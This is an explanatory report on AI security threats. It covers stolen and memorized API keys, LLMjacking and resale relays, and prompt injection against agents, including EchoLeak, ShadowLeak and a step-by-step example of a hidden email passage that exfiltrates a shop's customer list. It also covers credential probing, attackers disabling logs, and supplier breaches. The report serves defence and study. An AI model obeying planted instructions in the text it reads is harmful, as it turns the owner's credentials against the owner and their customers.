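Thieves can also take keys that their owners never published. Developers build software from packages other people have written, and a package can often run code during installation with the permissions of the person or program installing it. A malicious package can search the machine for credentials and send them to its maker.

The Shai-Hulud campaigns of 2025 did this on a large scale through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. In a new wave that began on November 24, the attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to create repositories and uploaded the stolen data there. GitGuardian analyzed the data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places. Each secret appeared about nine times on average, so an owner who deletes one copy has probably left others.

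Unlike the secrets that GitGuardian counts in public code, these had certainly been stolen, although the totals don't show how many still worked. Fifty-nine percent of the machines were CI/CD runners, which build, test and release software automatically, rather than personal computers. Teaching developers to keep their laptops clean would not have protected the credentials on the runners.

GitGuardian expects agents to make developers' machines more attractive targets, because people give agents access to files, terminals and stored credentials in one place. An agent that installs packages on its own can also install a malicious one without anyone looking at the package's name.

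### Text that models memorized

Companies train language models on large amounts of public code, some of which contains API keys. A model learns to predict the next piece of text, so it may reproduce a key that appears often in its training data or follows a distinctive line of code.

In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider who sees only a commercial model's output could recover such keys. This is difficult because models also invent strings that look like keys. To tell real keys from invented ones, the researchers trained open models on code containing known keys, then checked the output against those keys. They also recovered masked credentials (with part of the text hidden) from three deployed systems, including Claude Code and a system from OpenAI.

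Memorized keys are probably less useful to a thief than keys on a web page, which anyone can copy exactly and trace to an owner. A memorized key may also have stopped working long ago. Still, in 2025 Leon reported 12,000 live keys and passwords in data used to train DeepSeek's models. Demir and colleagues object that the search did not separate sensitive credentials from keys that are public by design. The objection is fair, but Google's map keys were also public by design, and a key that was harmless when a crawler archived the page can give access to private data by the time a model reproduces it.

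If a model trained by someone else has memorized an API key, the key's owner can't delete it from the model but can revoke it, which disables every copy.

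## What happens to stolen model access

LLMjacking is the use of a language model through stolen credentials. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the word in May 2024. Its report *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes thieves who took AWS credentials from a web server with a known flaw and used them to look for Claude models on Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models from several developers. Brucato suspected that they planned to sell the access, because their tools referred to a program that lets many people share one pool of accounts. Citing an investigation by Google, *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a service called Jet Night was using stolen keys to sell "unlimited" use of leading models for about $60 a month.

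### From a stolen key to a bill

A thief first has to find out what a credential can do. The script that Brucato examined could check credentials for ten AI services without sending any model a real prompt. On Bedrock, it sent a request that was certain to fail and read the error message. An error about the request's contents, rather than a refusal of access, meant that the credential worked for that model. The script also checked whether the owner logged prompts and answers, since the pooling program avoids AWS keys with logging switched on. By September 2024, some attackers were switching the logs off themselves, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024).

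Thieves can test a stolen key within seconds, but it may not be used until much later. Heaton describes an experiment in which Stony Brook University researchers hid working keys in 300 decoy container images (ready-to-run software packages) on public registries. A bot tested one of the AWS keys 7.86 seconds after publication. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks, until someone spent the balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think thieves had checked the keys, resold them and held them until a buyer used them.

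In October and early November 2026, Amazon saw AI agents sorting stolen keys. It had set up decoy servers that looked like AI services, and the agents sent them requests containing notes on their own campaigns. The agents graded each key by whether it worked and what it could reach, and gave a low value to any key that had been public for more than 30 days. GitGuardian found that most secrets from 2022 still worked in 2026. If that is also true of model keys, the agents undervalue many usable ones. Heaton reports that in the largest campaign, the agents searching for more keys ran on stolen ones.

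A working credential may not be enough to get access to a model. In 2024 cloud customers had to request access to models before using them, sometimes by filling in a short form, which Brucato considered a speed bump rather than a barrier. Four months later Sysdig saw attackers making the requests on their victims' behalf. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a similar case from May 2026, which CrowdStrike investigated. The cloud service at first blocked the attacker from using its models. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and completed the requirements for model access in the victim's administrative console. According to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), several victims in Google's investigation had never activated a model service before the attackers did,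 so even a company that doesn't use AI can get a large AI bill.

The thief can then pass the access on. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google has started to see some criminals specialize in breaking in while others resell the access. The resellers run relays, also called transfer stations. A relay gives each customer a key it has generated, without revealing the real credentials. When a customer sends a request, the relay picks a credential from its pool, forwards the request to the model provider, returns the answer and charges the customer. Many relays run on the same few open-source programs. In some cases Unit 42 has handled, thieves connected an exposed credential to a relay within minutes.

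The model provider receives requests with a valid credential and bills the credential's owner. In the CrowdStrike case, nearly 200,000 requests went out in two minutes before the service began to throttle them. They varied in length, model and region, as requests from many unrelated customers would. One attacker in Google's cases repeatedly created and deleted accounts inside the victim's cloud and watched the billing page to see how much the victim owed.

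### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Incident responders usually learn of a relay from the logs of a company it has harmed. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) instead used honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks on them. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the honeypots of their employer, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The attackers were looking for AI services that owners had left open to the internet without a password, so they did not need a stolen key.

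Bots scanned the internet for open services. Machines linked to a site called silver.inc tested the services that public scans had found, within two to eight hours on average, to see which models were available and how good their answers were. The site sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Cohen and Fogel traced it to someone who uses the name "Hecker", which appeared in the greeting on the site's administration page.

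The 35,000 sessions were attacks on bait, so they show how hard criminals are looking for open services but not how many real ones they have hijacked. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* associates all the sessions with silver.inc, but Cohen and Fogel's own account also describes what they believe was a different group probing MCP servers. By late January, this second campaign made up 60% of the attack traffic. The group was probably after the files and databases behind the servers, which can be worth more than the use of a model. Pillar Security sells protection against both kinds of attack.

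### Model access compared with mining

Thieves have long used stolen cloud credentials to mine cryptocurrency. They start machines on the victim's account to run calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with coins. This takes days, and the thieves have to keep the new machines from being noticed. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* points out that thieves with stolen model access have no machines to start or hide, because the model already runs on the provider's. They can sell the access as soon as the credential passes its test. Mining charges build up gradually, while LLMjacking can produce large charges within hours. According to Muncaster, Google expects criminals to favor LLMjacking from now on.

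Mining has the advantage that a cryptocurrency network pays anyone who does the calculations, while a thief with model access has to find people who want to use it. Relays solve this problem, but even if the thief runs no infrastructure, the relay operator has to run a server, attract customers and take payments. A stolen key also becomes worthless once the victim revokes it, whereas a miner keeps the coins after the victim shuts the machines down. Jet Night has admitted to outages, which Google attributes to victims revoking their keys.

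A relay that pays nothing for its models can profit at almost any price. At silver.inc's discounts, a relay would take in 40 to 60 cents for each dollar of use that a victim pays for. Jet Night's flat fee probably brings in much less, so the victim's loss can be many times the thief's gain. According to Sugue, a service that also charged $60 a month passed almost $1 million in model costs to one company. Covering that bill would take about 16,000 monthly subscriptions.

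### The ceiling on a day's charges

Brucato estimated in 2024 that LLMjacking could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. This was a calculation, not a bill. On Bedrock, an account could process at most 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2 in each region (a group of data centers with its own quota). Input cost $8 per million tokens and output $24, so an equal mix cost $16. A thief who used the full quota in four regions, every minute for a day, would spend:

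0.5 million tokens × $16 per million × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

With Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model, Sysdig raised the estimate to over $100,000 by September 2024.

The same calculation with the limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives lower figures for the company's own API. The page lists 2,000,000 input and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. At November 2026 prices, input and output each cost $8 a minute, for a total of $23,040 a day. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token but has a quarter of the limits, so its maximum daily cost is half as high. The two models' limits are separate, so a thief could use up both.

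AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026) gives a default quota of 5,000,000 tokens a minute, ten times Brucato's figure. Brucato assumed equal amounts of input and output, but output tokens now use up the quota at a rate that depends on the model (AWS, *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*), so the last row below counts input only. That row combines the Sonnet 4.5 quota with the Bedrock price of a newer model, taken from LLMReference's *Claude Opus 5 on AWS Bedrock*, so it is an illustration, not the limit of any actual account.

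| Service and model | Tokens per minute | Price per million tokens | Charges in a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude 2, four regions (2024) | 500,000 per region | $16 on average | $46,080 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 2,000,000 input, 400,000 output | $4 input, $20 output | $23,040 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 500,000 input, 100,000 output | $8 input, $40 output | $11,520 |
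| Bedrock, Claude Opus 5 price with Sonnet 4.5 quota, four regions (2026) | 5,000,000 input per region | $5.50 input | $158,400 |

Limits on requests and spending would keep many accounts from ever reaching these amounts. Ziva, which runs a small online service on Bedrock, complained in 2026 that AWS allowed it five requests a minute with Claude Opus 4.6 instead of the default 10,000. Anthropic also limits monthly spending. The limit for Tier 4 accounts was $5,000 in December 2025, according to Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*. A thief using Opus 5.5 at full speed would hit that limit in a little over five hours. But a large company may have much higher limits, and a thief inside its cloud can use several models at once.

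### Investigated cases and victims' accounts

Incident responders, who see the victims' logs, have reported the largest known bills. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google, 2026) gives figures from the company's Mandiant responders for victims in finance, retail, technology and transportation. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some companies they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. In one case, an attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours.

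The thefts of nearly $1 million that Unit 42 worked on also involved relays. In some of its cases, the firm traced huge numbers of requests to sites running a common relay program. Neither Unit 42 nor the press reports of Google's investigation name the victims, so the two firms' million-dollar cases could overlap. Both firms sell security services, and companies tend to call in responders when the loss is large, so the typical loss may be far smaller than in these cases. CrowdStrike did not give a final bill for the two-minute burst it reported.

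Accounts from victims, or from people who speak for them, are harder to check. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, described on LinkedIn how a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day. Thieves had taken long-lived keys from one of its rented machines and used them to run Claude on Bedrock. The agency had been trying out a chatbot built on Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line of models, and expected to pay less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had stopped requiring customers to turn models on before using them. InfoQ's retelling of the story mentions no refund.

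The $82,000 Gemini bill that Truffle Security cited is also self-reported. The victim, a three-person firm, put the charge at $82,314, and it is unclear whether Google waived it.

The agency's bill was roughly a thousand times its usual monthly bill, so a small customer can't count on having limits as low as Ziva's. Unit 42 finds that victims have very little recourse to recover the money, and warns that the cost could bankrupt a small business. If a provider does cancel the charge, it takes on part of the loss, because it has already done the computing.

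### What relay customers receive

In 2024 much of the demand came from people who wanted a model to play a character. Sysdig read the prompts of attackers who had not checked for logs, and about 95% of the content was role-play, most of it sexual. One user was a student working on a chatbot project at a university in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services. More recently, Unit 42 has found that many relay customers are developers looking for a low price. They may not know where the access comes from.

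Academic researchers use relays too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell model access in places where the official provider does not, and found them in the code of 187 papers. Peer-reviewed journals or conferences had accepted 116 of those papers. The study calls the services "shadow APIs", a term for services that sell access under their own credentials and do not disclose how they reach the model, whether or not they use stolen keys.

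The researchers examined three of the most popular services in detail. They identified which model was answering by sending carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Of 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed this check and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through all three services. Customers would see results like these if they paid for one model and got a weaker one. But Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model's answers is evidence of substitution and not proof, and they do not extend the result to the 14 services they did not examine.

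Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions that the genuine models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. They put each question to the relays and the official APIs five times and flagged relays whose accuracy clearly differed from that of the official APIs. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time, so the link between low prices and poor answers is plausible but not established. The worst relay answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API.

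A relay that the test doesn't flag may still be substituting another model. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, and their test detected the substitution in only 4% of runs. Relays also change over time, and when the researchers retested them 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag.

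Low prices can also be misleading, because the relay reports how many tokens the customer used. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. At Anthropic's price for Opus 5, $5 per million, 60,000 extra tokens add 30 cents to a request that might otherwise cost a cent or two. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at six relays, and the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent, including the unexplained extra tokens at one relay. A relay may have added hidden instructions to the request or inflated the count, and the customer cannot tell which.

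The risk is greater for customers who run agents. A relay can read and change everything that passes through it, including the tool calls that the agent's host program carries out. Four of the relays returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, but none did so in the second round. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless requests about code and software setup. They did not test whether relays store conversations or misuse credentials that appear in them. Unit 42 warns that operators may search customers' sessions for sensitive data, which could make the customers the next victims.

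These 20 relays were also probably among the more respectable ones, because Wu and colleagues left out services that required cryptocurrency, had no English interface or demanded large deposits.

### Repackaged free access

A relay can offer low prices without stealing from anyone's account. Many AI companies offer limited free use of their models on a website or in an app, and programmers have written software that opens this free use to other programs. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that do this, 93% of them created in 2026. They traced 1,588 paths by which the projects obtain answers from 64 services. The most common source was DeepSeek's website, which 105 projects used. The press has also reported on a program that turns the customer-service chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, into a coding assistant.

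On 83% of the paths, the project imitates the requests the product's own web page or app would send. On 19%, it can choose or switch between accounts, so it can use another when one account's free allowance runs out.

Unlike LLMjacking, this kind of freeloading leaves no customer with a bill. The provider loses computing power that it was giving away on certain conditions. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or passing the service on to others. The two categories overlap when a project uses a stolen login to reach someone else's free allowance, which is theft, although the victim loses only the allowance.

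The count of 513 projects can't be used to estimate how much LLMjacking there is, because Hou and colleagues excluded paths that rely only on paid subscriptions or developer keys. It is also a poor measure of freeloading, since anyone can publish a project that nobody uses. The median project had one star on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like, and ten projects had 89% of all the stars.

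A relay can draw on free accounts, promotional credits, paid accounts and stolen accounts at the same time, and its customers see the same interface in each case. Stolen accounts are plentiful. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data that malware had collected from 5,871 computers and that someone had released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of sign-in sessions that were still valid. A thief can use these to enter an account without the password or a second check such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

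### Legal action

The best-known lawsuit is Microsoft's against a group it calls Storm-2139. In January 2025 Microsoft made public a civil case in a US federal court, accusing the group of using customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, and reselling the access. Buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The next month Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, which disrupted the business, but a US civil judgment is hard to enforce against people in other countries.

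Public exposure has not always stopped resellers. The site silver.inc was still selling access when Cohen and Fogel published their findings about it, including the operator's aliases.

Providers have weaker tools against relays that resell paid accounts or free allowances, because this resale breaks a contract but may not be a crime. A provider can suspend the accounts, but the relay can open new ones. To sue, the provider would first have to find out who runs the relay. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who did not disclose their identity, and only one had a valid company registration. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper.

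## How outsiders act through an agent's connected services

An outsider can use an agent's permissions without copying its API key. The agent holds valid credentials for its owner's mail, files and order system, and it also reads text written by strangers. If that text changes which tool calls the model produces, the host program runs the calls the stranger wanted with the owner's credentials. Outsiders can also get in through the companies that make connected software, because one supplier may store the access permissions that hundreds of customers have granted it.

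### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A model receives its context as a single run of text, which may include both the owner's request and an email the agent has just fetched. Host programs label the parts, and developers train models to follow the owner rather than the email. However, the labels are also text, and training makes a model likely but not certain to respect them.

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, web page or shared document. If the model treats the text as an instruction, it outputs a tool call, and the host program runs the call with a credential that the owner stored for other purposes. Models don't always obey planted text, but an attacker may need only one success. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, a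 co-founder of the security company Aim Security, compares such an agent to "a person that does everything he reads", which overstates how readily models obey.

The service checks only the credential and its scope, so it accepts the request. Computer scientists call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, because someone without its authority has tricked it into using that authority for them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that also held the computer company's billing records. A user with no access to the folder asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

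*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardy's problem to agents that have broad authority and take instructions from untrusted sources. An agent is easier to confuse than the compiler was, because any sentence in the agent's context might redirect it, whereas the compiler's user could interfere only through the file name.

Hiding the credential from the model doesn't stop an outsider from using the service through the agent. Kenney and colleagues describe a design in which the model names a connection and a separate, trusted component adds the credential to the outgoing request. In September 2026 they ran 16 checks on Corvic Security Vault, their employer's product, and all 16 passed. Code running in the agent's environment could use GitHub but couldn't find the GitHub credential in its settings, the usual files or its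 own request. The vault also didn't send the credential to unrelated sites.

The vault protects a credential from theft, but an agent that never sees the credential can still use it to delete a file. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection through fetched material fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell from 20 to 15. The researchers based these scores on their own judgment and did not test the vault with injection attacks.

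### Harmless connections in combination

Suppose the owner of the online shop connects the agent to the shop's mailbox, its stored files and a tool that opens web pages, so that it can help customers who ask where their parcels are. An outsider could then obtain the customer list as follows:

1. The outsider sends the shop an email that looks like an ordinary question about a parcel. It also contains a passage meant for the agent, in a form that a person is unlikely to notice.
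2. The owner asks the agent to summarize the new mail. The host program fetches the messages with the mail credential and adds them to the context, including the hidden passage.
3. The model treats the passage as part of its task and outputs a tool call to open the customer list. The host program fetches the list with the storage credential, which covers that file.
4. The model outputs a tool call to open a web page, with some of the customers' details in the address. A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and the site's server receives it with the request.
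5. The outsider, who runs that site, reads the details in the server's log. The agent finishes its summary, and the owner sees nothing unusual.

The owner's permissions allowed every step. The theft required an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

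The number of connections is a poor guide to the danger, because some of them supply two or three of these ingredients at once:

| Connection | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, reading only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mailbox, reading and sending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored files, reading only | Yes | If outsiders can add or edit files | No |
| Opening any web page | Usually not | Yes | Yes, in the address |

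If an agent can both read and send email, an outsider can use the mailbox alone to plant instructions and receive stolen data. If the agent can read stored files and open web pages, those files are vulnerable even without email access, because a web page can also contain the instructions and receive the data.

An owner who approves connections one at a time can easily miss a risk that comes from combining two of them. One employee might connect the files in March and another might add web access in June, each for a good reason. Ten connections make 45 pairs, and the two connections that create the risk may belong to different departments.

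Willison's combination applies only to data theft. An agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds might send money to a stranger without revealing anything private. Planted text could also make an agent delete records, or keep it running and inflate its owner's bill. Blocking every way to send data out would not prevent any of these harms.

### The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can search an organization's emails, documents and chats to answer an employee's question. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months studying how it worked, and in January 2025 they found a way to extract data from it by sending an email. They published the attack on June 11 under the name EchoLeak.

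The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot. When Copilot retrieved the email while preparing an answer, it followed the instructions, collected data from elsewhere in the organization and put it in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) analyzes the attack as a combination of ordinary features. Anyone can email an employee, Copilot needs access to company documents to be useful, and its answers could trigger requests to outside addresses.

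Aim Security called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click anything in the email. Gruss told Fortune that Copilot scans a user's mail in the background. But Kumar and colleagues, whose registry includes the case, say Copilot retrieved the email while the employee was using the assistant, so the attacker had to wait until the employee asked Copilot something that brought up the email.

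Nobody has documented harm to a customer. Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers, so Kumar and colleagues class the case as a demonstration, although the paper they cite for it has "real-world exploit" in its title. Microsoft runs the service and is better placed than anyone to look for past attacks, but it also has an interest in finding none. It gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, but these scores measure how serious an attack could be, not whether one took place.

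According to Goldman, Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May. Gruss considered this very slow and thought it was partly because the attack was new and Microsoft's teams first had to understand it. Microsoft had already tried to block such attacks at several points, but Aim's researchers had found a way past each one. Microsoft has since disclosed and fixed at least one more flaw that let outsiders obtain information from Copilot (*CVE 2026 42824*).

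### Success rates and defenses

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked every time in repeated controlled tests. It targeted ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that researches a question over many steps, when the agent had access to the user's Gmail account and the web. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent look for sensitive messages in the inbox and then visit a web address that contained what it had found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that, because the request came from OpenAI's servers, a company that monitored only its own browsers and computers might have no record of it.

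The 100% rate applies to one attack on one product. Researchers tend to publish the version of an attack that works, so the figure shows how reliable a well-prepared injection can be, not how often an average one succeeds.

Benchmarks test many attacks under the same conditions. AgentDojo gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases in simulated services such as mail. It checks what has changed in those services afterward, so an agent that only writes about obeying a planted instruction doesn't count as compromised. Kumar and colleagues found that the 1,054 cases in another benchmark, InjecAgent, cover only three of the 12 kinds of attack surface in their registry. An agent could therefore do well on InjecAgent and still be vulnerable through kinds of connection the benchmark doesn't test.

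A low success rate per attempt may also give little protection, because sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each email has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A defense that reduced the rate per email to 0.1% would lower the overall chance to about 10%. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, since a model that ignores one email will probably ignore an identical copy. An attacker would therefore vary the text, though the owner might notice a hundred strange emails.

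Some defenses try to mark the boundary between instructions and data more clearly, so the model is less likely to confuse them. Kenney and colleagues cite an older comparison of ten defenses, which found none of them robust, and conclude that no published defense fully prevents prompt injection.

Other defenses use ordinary software to check the model's tool calls in case the model is fooled. A design called CaMeL works out the steps of a task from the owner's request alone, then enforces rules about what each tool call may do with which data. A request to summarize the shop's mail doesn't involve the customer list, so a system like this could block access to the list, however persuasive the email was. Checking is harder when the right action depends on the message, as when an owner asks the agent to do whatever a supplier's email requires.

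The host program can also reject tool calls that the owner has forbidden. Wu and colleagues recommend this to relay customers because it blocks forbidden calls from the relay as well.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, let these companies connect it to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their sales and support records. Each company that did so gave Drift permission to access its Salesforce account, and Salesloft held the resulting credentials. In August 2025 a thief used those credentials to copy data from hundreds of companies, without having to trick the chat agent or learn any company's password.

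The intrusion had begun months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident responders. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' grants. The news site CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or AWS, or why the grants were in the AWS environment.

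Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google, which investigated the thefts, describe what the thief did next in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025). From August 8 to at least August 18, the thief exported large amounts of data from many customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. On August 9, the thief also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift. The thief did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

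One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days studying it, counting the records and checking how many requests Salesforce would accept. On August 17 the thief exported the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

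Some customers had pasted credentials into their support cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 API credentials it had issued to customers, and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity involving them. The customers affected may never have heard of Drift. The thief had gone from a supplier to Cloudflare and then to Cloudflare's customers, without breaking into Cloudflare's own systems.

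On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce grants, so the stolen ones stopped working. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two services but didn't mention the theft. On August 23, six days after the export, Cloudflare learned that it was affected. Google at first described the problem as limited to Salesforce, but on August 28 it advised Drift customers to treat every credential connected to the product as potentially stolen.

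Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for services connected to its Salesforce account every week. But the thief was in the account for only four and a half days, so a weekly change could have come too late. A thief who still had access to the supplier's systems could also have stolen the new secrets.

The number of victims is uncertain. Austin Larsen, of Google, told CyberScoop that more than 700 organizations were "potentially impacted", which is not a count of confirmed thefts. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) gives a figure of up to 700 for a year-long campaign that included Drift, and attributes the campaign to a criminal group called ShinyHunters. Google called the Drift thief UNC6395 and Cloudflare used the name GRUB1, so these reports may not all be about the same people.

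SC Media also describes a simpler method that doesn't involve a supplier. Attackers persuaded employees to authorize a malicious version of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving records. The attackers could then read the data through Salesforce's normal interface.

Thefts through suppliers continued in 2026. In June, Klue, which makes software for tracking competitors, found an intruder in the systems that connect it to its customers' sales records. Millward (2026) reports in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that the affected customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

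### From Context AI to Vercel's customers

The 2026 case most relevant to agents began at Context AI, a small company that had offered an AI workspace for making documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users could let the workspace's agents act in their other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company discovered an intruder in its AWS environment in March, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the environment down. In April it learned from Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies, that the intruder had probably also stolen the permissions that gave agents access to users' other applications.

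Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the workspace with a company Google account and chosen "Allow All" on the consent screen. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to reach the employee's Vercel account and then the company's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted environment variables in which Vercel's customers had stored API keys and other secrets.

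Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading the value later. The attacker obtained only variables without this mark. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It declared the incident closed on October 16.

Vercel traces the incident to the breach at Context AI, while Context AI points out that Vercel's settings allowed an employee to grant such broad permissions. Both contributed, because the attacker stole the grant through the breach and could have done much less with one limited to a few documents.

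Context AI's response in March could not have fully contained the theft. Shutting down its AWS environment removed the intruder from that environment, but Google decides whether to accept a grant for a Google account, so a copied grant can keep working until it expires or someone revokes it. Vercel's security team had little reason to look for such a grant, because Vercel had never bought Context AI's product. Vercel warned that the theft might affect hundreds of the app's users in many organizations, and published the app's identifier so other companies could check whether their employees had authorized it.

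## How agents overspend when nobody attacks them

An agent can run up a large bill without an attacker, even when its owner asked for something sensible and each of its requests was within its permissions. Some of the waste comes from how providers bill long runs. The rest comes from agents that don't stop, or that rent far more than the job needs.

### Why long runs cost so much

Because a host program sends the whole history again with every call, doubling the number of calls more than doubles the input. Zhang and colleagues, who study attacks on agents' bills, start from the harmless case. Suppose that the context begins at *P* tokens and that each call adds *T* more. The first call processes *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T* and the third *P* + 2*T*. Over *N* calls, the total input is:

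*N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

The *T* term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, because the owner pays for each addition again on every later call. If *P* is 5,000 and *T* is 2,000, 50 calls process 2.7 million input tokens and 500 calls process 252 million, about 93 times as many.

The table uses Claude Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 per million for cached input. It leaves out the cost of output and any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

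| Calls | Tokens in the last call | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost if every repeat is cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | $0.56 | $0.12 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2.7 million | $10.80 | $0.93 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10.4 million | $41.60 | $2.85 |
| 500 | 1,003,000 | 252 million | $1,008 | $54.21 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longest run by about 95%, but the cost still climbs much faster than the number of calls. Even with perfect caching, the 500-call run costs 58 times as much as the 50-call run. Perfect caching is also hard to maintain for that long. If an agent waits too long for a slow test to finish, the cached text can expire before its next call. For the last of the 500 calls, that raises the cost from about 21 cents to $4.

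Real additions vary in size, and large ones cost more the earlier they arrive. The 125,000-token research paper that costs 50 cents to read on Opus 5.5 will cost about $13 if the agent opens it at the start of a 500-call run and the host program never drops it, but only 50 cents if the agent opens it at the end.

A host program can avoid much of this by replacing the history with a summary. Doing so after every 50 calls, with a 5,000-token summary, would cut the tokens processed in the 500-call run from 252 million to about 29 million, plus roughly another million to write the summaries. Each summary also changes the text after the standing instructions, so the next call can't use most of the cache.

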